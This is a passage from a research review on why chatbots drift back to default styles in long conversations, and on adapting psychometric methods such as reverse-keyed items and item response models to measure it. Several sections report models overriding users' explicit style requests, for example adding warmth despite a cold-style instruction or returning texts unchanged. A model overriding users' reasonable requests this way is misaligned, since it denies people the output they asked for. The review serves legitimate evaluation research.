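The effect on behavior was less clear. Xiang told a small Qwen chat model to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. The model kept to French for all eight turns in 78% of 32 conversations, and in 84% to 91% when Xiang increased its attention to the instruction. With so few conversations, the increase could be due to chance. Xiang also found that raw attention weights are a poor guide to what information a model uses, because much of the weight falls on tokens that carry nothing specific to the prompt. The fall in attention from 8% to 0.6% in *Style Amnesia* is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

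Dilution doesn't make forgetting inevitable, either. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting how strongly a model expresses a requested concept, found that the concept weakened over ten turns. The researchers then trained a second version with the same architecture, placing unrelated earlier conversation before half of its training requests. Its score for expressing the concept stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over the ten turns, while the original's had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. Some of the fading may come from too little training on long conversations.

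A chatbot can imitate its earlier replies because they become part of the text it continues. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that errors and quirks of style can spread from one reply to the next in this way. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) links similar imitation to attention on matching parts of earlier replies, but its evidence doesn't prove that this attention causes the imitation.

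Imitation of earlier replies should at first help a model keep a requested style, because the first replies follow the request. In Xiang's tests of free writing, a classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the output with more than 80% accuracy after 512 tokens, although it could no longer detect the prompt's genre. The text already written in that language kept the model writing in it. Imitation therefore can't start a return to the default style, but it could speed one up once a few replies have drifted toward that style.

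**Attraction to a trained character.** A model may tend to return to the role of helpful assistant that it learned in post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this role in the internal activity of three open models. They had each model play 275 characters and compared its average activity for each character with its activity when it answered normally. The characters differed mainly along a range from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the consultants. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average character to the default assistant. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant made it more willing to claim another identity.

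A model therefore has a measurable default character, but the same paper gives reasons to doubt that the model tends to return to it. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt, models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close a model was to this character, but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties models to the assistant character.

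This suggests that what the user asks for may matter more than how long the conversation has lasted. It would explain why the fictional characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about its life. It fits the cold style less well, because that style moved furthest toward the default in mental health, the subject closest to the conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw models leave the default. Warmth and assistant-like behavior may be separate, so a model could become warmer while moving away from its assistant character.

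Models seem to settle into styles of their own over a long conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, and each model's final replies had a recognizable character across 20 topics. But when two different models debated, they tended to move toward each other's usual style, some much more than others.

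Any of these patterns might also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that three open models' divergence from a GPT-4.1 reference fluctuated around a stable level over about eight turns. Because high divergence tended to fall on the next turn, they infer a restoring force. Random fluctuation around a fixed average would produce the same pattern, so the evidence for leveling off is stronger than the evidence for a restoring force.

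### An experiment to separate them

Fading attention to the instruction and attraction to the default style both predict a return to the default, so observing the drift can't distinguish them. A constant attraction would be just as strong at turn 1, so it could explain a later drift only if the instruction's effect weakened; otherwise, the attraction itself must grow.

To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could take conversations that have already drifted, say at turn 50, and edit the history before the model answers again. One edit moves the instruction next to the latest message. Another replaces the model's earlier replies with ones of the same length that fully follow the instruction. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

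| Edit | Fading attention | Imitation | Growing attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the instruction | Requested style returns | Drift remains | Drift remains |
| Replace the earlier replies | Drift remains | Requested style returns | Drift remains |
| Do both | Requested style returns | Requested style returns | Drift remains |

The last row is the most informative. If some of the default style survives both edits, neither a distant instruction nor bad examples can explain it. Attraction would then be the best remaining explanation, and in open models researchers could check whether the internal activity had also moved toward the assistant. They would need to keep the user's messages the same, since those can shift that activity too.

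The recall test in *Style Amnesia* was similar to the first edit, and it removed about half of the loss in GPT-4o mini's sad voice, which suggests that the loss has more than one cause.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested something like the second edit on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." Average task scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers scored tasks such as coding and math, so the effect on style is still unknown. Style could well be more sensitive, because every earlier reply is an example of style, but many contain nothing that affects the next answer.

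### Protecting users and overriding them

Reani and colleagues divide their results into three kinds of developer control. Safety gating blocks a harmful persona, civility steering softens an abrasive one, and affective default lock-in makes it hard for users to opt out of warmth. They consider the first justified and the second understandable. The third worries them because a user may have good reasons to want a chatbot that doesn't act like a friend. Warm, humanlike replies can encourage people to trust a system too much or to depend on it emotionally. They therefore want developers to separate fixed safety rules from style defaults that users can contest.

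The distinction is useful, but the distance measure doesn't capture it. Sarcasm and coldness both show up as a shrinking distance, and one case is more troubling than the other only if we make a judgment about what users are entitled to. The word "lock-in" also suggests a deliberate policy, but fading attention could produce the same numbers without anyone intending it. Either way, users can't keep the style they asked for, but a developer would fix an unwanted policy differently from a weakness in long conversations.

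The models' resistance also did not reliably match the risk. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model, 100 times, a system prompt for a psychologically harmful persona and a user's message about mental health. DeepSeek-V3's service blocked every attempt, and GPT-4o mini refused or overrode every one. Gemini complied every time. Yet Gemini's cold style, which was meant to be useful and harmless, became warmer over the conversation.

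If a patient asks for a dosing schedule without condolences, a chatbot that keeps adding sympathy is overriding a reasonable request. But if the same patient mentions suicide at turn 60, a warmer reply may be right despite the instruction. The cold style faded most in mental health, where such messages are most likely. Comparing replies to messages that signal danger with replies to routine ones would show whether the extra warmth went mainly to the users who needed it.

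## Using opposite requests to separate style from compliance

A chatbot that writes 45 words whatever the user says will pass every test that asks for fewer than 50. Only a request for a longer answer would show that the chatbot wasn't responding to the limit. Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires. If every statement on an anxiety scale describes an anxious person, someone who agrees with everything looks anxious. They fixed this by reversing some of the statements, and researchers could reverse some requests about style in the same way.

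### Statements that point in opposite directions

Anxiety makes a person more likely to agree with "I worry about things" and less likely to agree with "I keep my cool", while acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, makes them more likely to agree with both.

Meyer and colleagues write this as an equation for a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

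Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale) and θ is the person's level of the trait. The keying, k, is +1 for a statement like "I worry about things" and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias, b, is positive for someone who tends to agree and negative for someone who tends to disagree.

Over many items the errors nearly cancel, so the average answers to the forward items (F) and the reverse-keyed items (R) are roughly:

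F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Half the difference therefore gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a person averages 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. The estimated trait is 3 + 1 = 4, and the estimated bias is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. With only forward items, the trait estimate would have been 4.5.

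These estimates are correct only if the habit adds the same amount to every answer. Consider a moderate worrier who would have answered 4 and 2 but answers 4 and 4 because of a strong habit of agreeing. The formulas give this person a trait of 3, which is an average worrier, because the habit closed the gap between the answers instead of raising both. Nobody can detect the mistake from the questionnaire, since the person's true level is unknown. Researchers studying requests about style have a large advantage here because they know what the user asked for.

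### What reversed items revealed about models

The same equations predict how forward and reverse averages will correlate across respondents. The correlation will be negative if people differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

For the five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues found correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 models. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, the model correlation of +0.68 gives 84%, and the human correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Across all five traits, the formula gives the 81 to 90% for models and the 9 to 16% for people.

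The result held in several checks. Five models gave the same number for every item, but with those models excluded, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, which models often misread, changed the correlations by at most 0.08. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, though their correlations were also positive.

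Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 scales and tasks, including lotteries in which the risky option was sometimes labeled A and sometimes B. Researchers usually judge a scale's reliability by how strongly its items correlate. For the models, that correlation averaged 0.61 on scales whose items nearly all pointed the same way, and fell to about zero on scales balanced between the two directions. The models' apparent consistency came from their bias, so they seemed to have stable traits when a scale had no reversed items.

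These results come from questionnaire answers and forced choices, not free text, so the 81 to 90% doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's default length remains when a user asks for brevity. But the same design applies to free text. A benchmark that asks only for short answers has the same weakness as a scale with no reversed items, because a model that is terse by habit gets full marks for compliance.

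### Asking for less and for more

Using this method with requests is still a proposal. In the simplest version, a researcher asks a model the same questions twice, first requesting 50-word answers and then, in a new conversation, 150-word answers. Two hypothetical models illustrate what could happen.

| Model | Asked for 50 words | Asked for 150 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 190 | 140 |
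| B | 130 | 150 | 140 |

Both models write 40 words too many on average, so half the sum gives them the same bias, but the difference between their answers distinguishes them. A's answers differ by 100 words, as much as the requests do, while B's differ by only 20. A user who wants 50 words from A can get them by asking for 10. If B kept responding at the same rate, it would still write 122 words for that request.

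The error in A is a constant shift. The error in B is a pull toward the default, which a simple formula can describe:

y = r + λ(D − r)

Here y is the length of the answer, r is the requested length and D is the model's default length. The pull, λ, is how far the answer misses the requested length, as a fraction of the distance from the request to the default. At λ = 0 the model writes the requested length, and at λ = 1 it writes its default length whatever the user requested. A value above 1 means the answer is further from the request than the default is.

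Rearranged, the formula is a straight line with slope 1 − λ:

y = (1 − λ)r + λD

B's answers grow by 20 words when the request grows by 100, so its slope is 0.2 and λ is 0.8. B also writes exactly 150 words when asked for 150. Under this formula, a model pulled toward its default length can match a request only if the two lengths are equal, so D is 150.

A has a slope of 1 and therefore no pull. But with λ at zero, the formula predicts answers of 50 and 150 words, and A wrote 90 and 190. Describing both models requires another term, c, for the constant shift:

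y = r + c + λ(D − r)

For A, c is 40 and λ is 0. For B, c is 0 and λ is 0.8.

When a user asks for none of a feature, the requested rate r is zero, and without a constant shift the pull λ is the share of the default that remains. In Freeburg's experiment, GPT-4.1 kept 34% of its em dashes under an explicit ban, which would make λ 0.34. But the remaining 3.86 dashes per 1,000 words could equally be a constant shift, and one request can't distinguish the two. Asking for 20 dashes per 1,000 words would help, because a pull of 0.34 toward the default of 11.51 predicts about 17, while a constant shift predicts about 24. The test would be useful as long as the model can count dashes well enough.

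### Why two lengths are not enough

The full formula has three unknowns (λ, c and D), but two requests provide only two equations. The slope gives λ, while the height of the line depends on both c and D. B's line is y = 120 + 0.2r. If B's default, the length it writes when the user specifies none, is 150 words, a pull toward that default explains the whole line. If the default is 400 words, the same line implies a constant shift of −200 words, and something other than the default is drawing B's answers toward 150 words. The researcher must therefore measure the default separately, on the same questions.

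Even when the default is known, a straight line fits any two points, so testing the formula takes a third request. B's line predicts 180 words when the user asks for 300. If B writes 290 instead, the formula is wrong for B, which follows long requests well and has trouble only with short ones.

The requests should include lengths both above and below the default. A pull toward the default should make answers too long when the request is below it, too short when the request is above it, and correct when the two are equal. A model that always writes 20% less than requested has a slope of 0.8, the same as a model with a pull of 0.2, but its answers are too short at every length. Poor counting could easily produce that pattern, and it got worse with longer texts in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, so researchers need to rule it out, especially for long requests.

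A straight line probably won't fit over a very wide range. *LIFEBench* reports that most models kept to moderate maximum lengths, but failures were noticeable at limits of 256 words or less. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reached 8,192 words when that length was requested. Models with extra training for long texts, such as LongWriter, wrote more under most length instructions and did worse on the short ones. This would be expected if training had raised their default length and left the pull toward it in place, but a constant increase across all requested lengths would look similar.

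Using a single λ also assumes that a model responds equally well in both directions. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked five families of models to make forced choices, such as which of two groups to save from death. They presented each choice without a cue, then with a cue favoring one option, and then with a matching cue favoring the other. A cue might be "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group.

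The cues moved the models' choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 3 points from rerunning the same prompts. In two of the three question sets, the models had no detectable preference in many cases, and in about 40% of those cases a cue in one direction worked significantly better than its opposite. Some cues backfired. With no cue, DeepSeek chose to save six old people over five young ones, but a cue in favor of the old made it save the young in six of eight trials.

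A model's preference without a cue explained only about 16% of the variation in how unequally it responded to the two cues. If the same is true of style, measuring a model's default style won't show how strongly the model resists requests to depart from it. The comparison is loose, though, because a cue about what someone else prefers is not an instruction, so ignoring it is not disobedience. For style requests, the result suggests estimating λ separately above and below the default and checking whether the two values agree.

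### Trying the formula on real answers

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* includes the measurements the formula needs, although its researchers collected them for another purpose. Eight models answered the same questions with no length limit and with several different limits. The table shows the average word count for four of the models. The last column shows how many extra words a model wrote for each extra word allowed as the limit rose from 50 to 200.

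| Model | No limit | Limit 50 | Limit 200 | Limit 1,000 | Slope, 50 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 185 | 504 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 42 | 146 | 612 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 0.47 |

Grok 4's slope is low because it left more of the allowance unused as the limit rose, which is permitted. Estimated from the slope alone, its pull toward its default length would be 0.53. Its default is 181 words, so a pull that strong would have produced an answer of about 119 words under the 50-word limit, but Grok 4 wrote 36. A researcher who hadn't measured the default could have mistaken the low slope for a habit that resists instructions.

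Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how sensitive the test can be. Its default is 422 words, so a pull of 0.1 would have added 37 words to a 50-word answer, but its answers averaged 49 words. The other models' averages also stayed under the limits, so the data show no sign of a pull toward a long default, at least for a single request in a short prompt. A small pull could still go undetected if a model aimed well below the limit.

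With a 1,000-word limit, all eight models wrote between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much as they did with no limit, even though their default answers were already far below 1,000 words. The limit evidently worked partly as a suggested length. A limit is therefore a poor request for fitting the formula, and "about 200 words" would be better.

Errors that all fall on one side of the requested length don't show that a model is pulled toward a default length. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), seven models that can read images were asked for critiques of 50 to 150 words. With one version of the prompt, 80.1% of the critiques were in that range, and with another, 63.3% were. Every miss was too long. GPT-5.5 and two other models never missed, while three older ones missed more than half the time. Either a constant shift or a pull toward a long default would explain the misses. Telling them apart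 would require asking for critiques longer than the default, which was 240 words or more in this study.

### When changing one feature changes another

A model can follow a request about length but also make the text more formal, which the user didn't ask for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in the requested feature and unrequested changes to other features.

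They had models rewrite news stories, social media posts, passages from novels and TV synopses, and scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 over the middle 95% of their 8,303 texts, so a length of 0 means 78 words and a length of 1 means 1,509. The four scores place each text at a point in what they call goal space, with separate points for the source text, the text the user wants and the model's rewrite.

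The steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the goal. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

- **Miscalibration** is the part of the miss that lies along the direction from source to goal, divided by the distance the user asked for.
- **Orthogonality** is the part at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.4 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.8 with the same formality. The model produces a text with difficulty 0.7 and formality 0.6. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality rose by 0.2 without being requested, out of a total movement of 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.55. The steering error is 0.22.

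With a single feature, miscalibration is the absolute value of λ, with the source text in place of the default. A model that changes too little when rewriting may therefore be staying close to the user's text rather than returning to its habitual style. The study measures how well models follow style requests but doesn't measure style persistence.

The main test had 2,048 requests, each asking for changes in three of the four features, in terms such as "slightly longer" or "much more formal". Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. But orthogonality stayed high in every model family. The lowest median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which means a typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

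High orthogonality can result from requested changes that a model carries out unevenly, as well as from the unrequested side effects that Chang and colleagues take it to show. If a user asks for equal increases in length and formality, and the model makes the full increase in length but none in formality, orthogonality is 0.71 even though no other feature has changed. Each prompt requested three changes, so some of the 0.718 probably reflects uneven compliance.

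Requests that mentioned only one feature of a pair give more direct evidence of side effects. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make texts harder to read, with no instruction about formality, it tended to make them more formal too. Chang and colleagues also found that the median steering error was 0.404 for requests to move both features in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions, such as "harder to read and less formal". Other families of models showed the same difference.

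Opposite requests can also reveal that a model links formality with difficulty. Such a model will seem to follow instructions as long as users want both to increase together. The link shows only when a user asks for one without the other.

### Why features move together

Part of the reason lies in how the features are built. The reading difficulty score is a school grade level that depends on sentence length and word length:

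grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formality score rises with nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The two scores share no inputs, but a model that replaces casual words with formal nouns will usually choose longer words.

One request was to make a social media post more formal but easier to read. Llama 3.1 8B called a schoolfriend "the individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". Its rewrite raised the average syllables per word from 1.1 to 1.7, which added about seven grade levels. After Chang and colleagues trained the model to reduce its steering error, it still used longer words than the original post, averaging 1.4 syllables, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. The shorter sentences took off about 3.9 grade levels, slightly more than the longer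 words added. The request was therefore feasible, and the first rewrite failed to carry it out.

Side effects were common in the main test even though the prompts included a warning that the model "MUST not change anything else". Replacing the warning with concrete editing advice reduced Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Picking the best of several attempts worked better. With four attempts, this small model had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first try.

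Training the 8B model on two features, difficulty and formality, reduced its average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119. Chang and colleagues also report that it learned to control the features more independently, since the gap in orthogonality (where lower is better) between same-direction and opposite-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap closed mainly because orthogonality on the easier, same-direction requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while on opposite-direction requests it hardly changed, from 0.330 to 0.317. Orthogonality before training was also artificially low because the model returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects by ignoring the user.

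Asking for one tone can similarly affect another. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to show one of thirteen qualities, such as friendliness, professionalism or curiosity. A judge model compared each answer with a neutral answer of about the same length on all thirteen qualities. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models seem less professional. Llama 3.1 8B's friendly answers, for instance, beat its neutral ones on professionalism only 37.6% of the time. Across all pairs of different qualities, asking for one moved the win rate for the other an average of 16.6 percentage points away from 50%.

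Cho and colleagues tried to fix the worst side effects by prompting, by further training and by adjusting the models' internal activity. These methods often restored the lost quality but weakened the one the user had asked for. Cho and colleagues suggest that the same words affect both qualities. If a model shows friendliness through jokes and exclamation marks, removing them makes the answer more professional but less friendly. Some side effects may therefore come from the language rather than the model, since a human writer would face the same trade-off. Asking people to write friendly and neutral versions of the same answers would show how much of this trade-off is unavoidable.

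### Features without a natural opposite

Length has an obvious opposite request, but many other features don't.

An answer either contains a list or doesn't, so the opposite of "no lists" is "use a list", and the researcher can work with rates instead of word counts. Suppose a model uses lists in 80% of its answers by default, in 95% when the user asks for one and in 30% when the user forbids them. Full compliance would put the last two rates 100 points apart, but they are only 65 points apart, so the pull toward the default is 0.35. That pull alone would give rates of 93% and 28%. The actual rates are both two points higher, which a constant shift accounts for.

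The natural opposite of sarcasm is sincerity, which is how most chatbots write by default. A request that matches the default doesn't test compliance, because the model would write that way without being asked. Asking for different degrees of sarcasm isn't a reliable alternative, because models don't distinguish degrees finely. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a model asked to convert ten intensity words into numbers produced only five different typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50 in every one of 30 runs. A model that wrote identically for "slightly sarcastic" and "somewhat sarcastic" might therefore be treating the words as synonyms, with no pull toward its default style.

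Numbered levels avoid some of this ambiguity. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) let users set qualities such as playfulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and measured how steeply a judge's scores rose with the requested level. That slope is close to the 1 − λ of the length formula, but only if the judge uses its scale as the user does, and it may not. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that models scoring clinical material avoided the ends of the scale, and that showing them scored examples only partly corrected this. Such a judge would make a fully obedient model look pulled toward the middle. Researchers could check for this by having the judge score texts that people wrote to be extremely playful or extremely dry.

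The wording of an opposite request can also cause problems. Survey researchers have known for decades that people respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow", although the two mean the same thing. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models on such pairs and on questions that differed only by typing errors. The typing errors significantly changed the answers of all nine models, although they don't change people's answers.

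Researchers should therefore compare the difference between a model's answers to two opposite requests with the difference between its answers to two wordings of the same request. If they word the requests for short and long answers differently, an effect of the wording could be mistaken for a pull toward the default. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* includes a control of this kind for word counts. It compares an "avoid" version of the request with the plain instruction, a longer positive sentence, and a positive sentence that puts the number at the end. If one of the positive sentences lowers compliance as much as the "avoid" version does, negation is probably not the cause.

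## Item response models of default style

If one chatbot meets 73% of the requests in a benchmark of style requests and another meets 50% in a different benchmark, the first isn't necessarily more obedient. Its benchmark may have asked only for easy things like "no headings", while the other asked for exact word counts. Even when both chatbots take the same benchmark, an average doesn't show whether a chatbot failed because it follows instructions poorly in general or because it strongly favors its default style.

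Item response models try to separate these things. They give the probability of each answer from properties of the respondent, here a chatbot, and of the item, here a request. A common version for items with two outcomes is:

P(request met) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chatbot's general compliance is θ, and the request's difficulty is b. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the request separates compliant chatbots from less compliant ones. These parameters enter the same logistic curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability.

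Suppose two chatbots are tested on different benchmarks and the discrimination parameter, a, is 1. A chatbot with a compliance of 0 meets 73% of requests with a difficulty of −1, and a chatbot with a compliance of 1 meets 50% of requests with a difficulty of 1. The second chatbot is more compliant but has the lower average because its requests are harder. Researchers can detect this only if the two benchmarks share some requests or chatbots, because otherwise nothing links their scales.

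The estimates are harder to interpret than percentages. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two systems with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. The software also produces estimates even when the item response model fits the data poorly. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), two earlier AI projects that used these methods, TinyBenchmarks and MetaBench, reported no statistics on how well their models fit.

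### Adding a style factor

Many requests have more than two outcomes. A chatbot that normally writes five lists might respond to "no lists" by writing one. Psychologists often analyze graded answers with the generalized partial credit model, and Meiser and colleagues explain in their tutorial how to add response styles to it. With one style, the probability that a respondent chooses category k is:

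P(k) = e^(αkθ + s_k η + d_k) / (the sum of the same expression over all categories)

Here θ is the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure, and α is how strongly the item reflects it. Because k multiplies θ, a higher θ favors higher categories. The term η is the strength of the respondent's style, and the researcher sets the weights s_k in advance to specify which categories that style favors. The intercepts d_k let some categories be more popular than others on a particular item.

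On a six-point scale numbered 0 to 5, extreme style has the weights 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and midpoint style has 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. To model both styles at once, the researcher adds a term for each.

Meiser and colleagues applied this to 477 people's ratings of eight statements about their own thinking. Four were about monitoring oneself during a task, such as "I deliberately assess my performance on all tasks", and four were about awareness of one's abilities. The model fit the answers better with style factors than without them, and extreme style had a larger effect than midpoint style. The two traits correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the styles, which suggests the model had separated traits from styles.

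The adjustment changed people's estimated traits in the expected directions. Estimates for the 20% of respondents with the strongest midpoint style moved away from the average, because a mild "4" from someone who avoids strong answers is evidence of more agreement than it seems. Estimates for the 20% with the strongest extreme style moved toward the average. Most people rated themselves highly, so the changes were largest among high scorers.

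These changes follow from the model's assumptions, so they don't show that the new estimates are more accurate. Zhang and Wang made a more independent check using nine items about German students' confidence in their learning. Confidence scores correlated at 0.17 with how often the students chose the ends of the scale on sixty unrelated items, and at −0.03 after adjustment with a partial credit model that included style factors. The adjustment therefore removed most of the contamination from extreme style, but confidence predicted grades no better, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.56 before.

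### Scoring explicit requests

Nobody appears to have fitted this model to explicit requests about style, so its use here is a proposal. A researcher could first measure a chatbot's default on the same tasks and then score each answer as follows:

- 0 if the chatbot kept its default
- 1 if it moved toward the request without reaching it
- 2 if it met the request

For example, if a chatbot writes about 200 words by default and the user asks for fewer than 50, an answer of 195 words scores 0, one of 90 words scores 1, and one of 45 words scores 2. In the formula, θ represents compliance and η represents the chatbot's preference for its default. The style weights for scores 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 0, so the preference raises only the probability of a 0.

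The table shows the probabilities for three hypothetical chatbots when all the intercepts are zero and α is 1.

| Compliance θ | Default preference η | Default kept | Partly changed | Request met | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |

In the first row, the three categories have weights of e^0, e^1 and e^2, or 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Dividing each weight by their total gives its probability. A default preference of 2 raises the first weight from 1 to 7.4. The second chatbot therefore keeps its default much more often than the first, but when it changes its style, it is just as likely as the first to change it completely.

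The second and third chatbots have the same average score, but the second tends either to ignore the request or to meet it fully, while the third often meets it only halfway. A developer might treat these problems differently, but couldn't distinguish them by average score alone.

The style score is relative to the other chatbots in the sample. If every chatbot had a default preference of 2, the probabilities would be the same as if none had a preference and the intercepts for the two higher scores were both lower by 2. A habit that all chatbots share therefore looks the same as a difficult request. Researchers usually set the average style to zero, so a score of zero means only that a chatbot favors its default as much as the average chatbot in the sample does. They still need to compare answers with and without the request directly to find out how much of a default remains.

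### Splitting an answer into decisions

Tree models treat one answer as the result of several yes-or-no decisions. Alarcon and Lee describe a common tree for a five-point scale. The respondent first decides whether to give a neutral answer, which would end the sequence at 3. Otherwise, they decide whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to do so strongly. The researcher recodes each rating into one yes-or-no item per decision and leaves later items blank if the sequence ended early. Respondents don't have to actually make the decisions in that order for the model to be used.

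Meiser and colleagues used a tree with five decision points for their six-point ratings. This would have turned the eight statements into 40 yes-or-no items, but one statement drew no strong disagreement, so they had to drop the item that separated strong from moderate disagreement with that statement. Their tree gave nearly the same results as the partial credit model, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.993 between the two sets of trait estimates.

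For explicit requests, the proposed tree has two decisions. Does the answer depart from the default? If so, does it reach the target?

P(departs) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁θ − η + d₁)))

P(reaches the target after departing) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₂θ + d₂)))

An answer scores 0 if it stays in the default style, 1 if it departs but misses the target, and 2 if it reaches the target. With a compliance of 1, no default preference, zero intercepts and both α's at 1, each step has a probability of 73%, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 27%, 20% and 53%. With a default preference of 2, these probabilities become 73%, 7% and 20%.

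These figures differ from those in the table because zero intercepts describe a harder request in the tree model. But the default preference has the same effect in both models. A preference of 2 divides the odds of departing from the default by about 7.4 and does not affect the split between partial and full changes.

The tree's main advantage is that each step can have its own difficulty. A chatbot that writes its usual 400 words has failed at the first step, departing from its default, while one that narrowly misses an exact word count has passed that step and failed at the second. Researchers could add a separate ability for the second step, such as counting, but they would then need requests that don't involve counting to estimate general compliance.

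*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* comes closest to this design. It used 105 political statements to test six chatbots: GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and a liberal and a conservative version of each. An item response model first estimated whether a chatbot would avoid taking a position, and a partial credit model then estimated the political leaning of the remaining answers. GPT-3.5 avoided a position 92.55% of the time, compared with 0.42% for its liberal version and 1.66% for its conservative one. GPT-3.5's political leaning therefore had to be estimated from few of its answers. The study shows that a two-stage analysis of free text is practical, but its prompts didn't ask for a particular style, so it didn't measure whether a default overrode a request.

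In a poorly specified tree, the style factor can partly measure content. In Zhang and Wang's tree, only midpoint style affected whether a student chose the middle of the scale. The resulting style factor correlated with grades at −0.34, but the share of midpoint answers on the sixty unrelated items correlated at only −0.11. The style factor probably also reflected real differences in confidence. Similarly, if only default preference affected the first step of a tree for requests, every chatbot that followed instructions poorly would appear to have a strong default style.

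Trees can also allow a style to strengthen over time. Meiser and colleagues cite a study in which response styles had more influence, relative to the trait, toward the end of a long questionnaire. A similar model could let default preference grow with each turn of a conversation, and so could describe the drift Reani and colleagues observed over 100 turns.

### Weak compliance or strong style?

If every request goes against a chatbot's default and researchers record only whether it met each one, they can't separate its compliance (θ) from its default preference (η), because the result depends only on the difference θ − η. A chatbot with a value of 2 for both will meet requests as often as one with zero for both, so making more requests won't distinguish them.

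Adding the middle score helps only because of the choice of style weights. With weights of 1, 0, 0, a strong default style makes partial changes rarer compared with the other two outcomes. But a default style can also persist in part. GPT-4.1 kept about a third of its em dashes when Freeburg banned them, and answers like that would often score 1. They could reasonably count as half style, with weights of 1, ½, 0. The formula would then depend only on θ − η/2, and the two causes would again be impossible to separate.

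Even with weights of 1, 0, 0, all the evidence comes from how often a chatbot scores 1. In 20 requests, the second chatbot in the table would make about three partial changes on average, and the third about seven. The third would make three or fewer by chance about 6% of the time.

Grading can also distort the estimate. Suppose a strict judge gives a 0 to half of the third chatbot's partial changes. Its scores are now 50%, 17% and 33%, and the formula gives a default preference of 1.8, though the chatbot has none. If the judge is equally strict with every chatbot, the intercepts will absorb much of the error. They won't if this chatbot's partial changes are smaller than other chatbots' and so more likely to get a 0.

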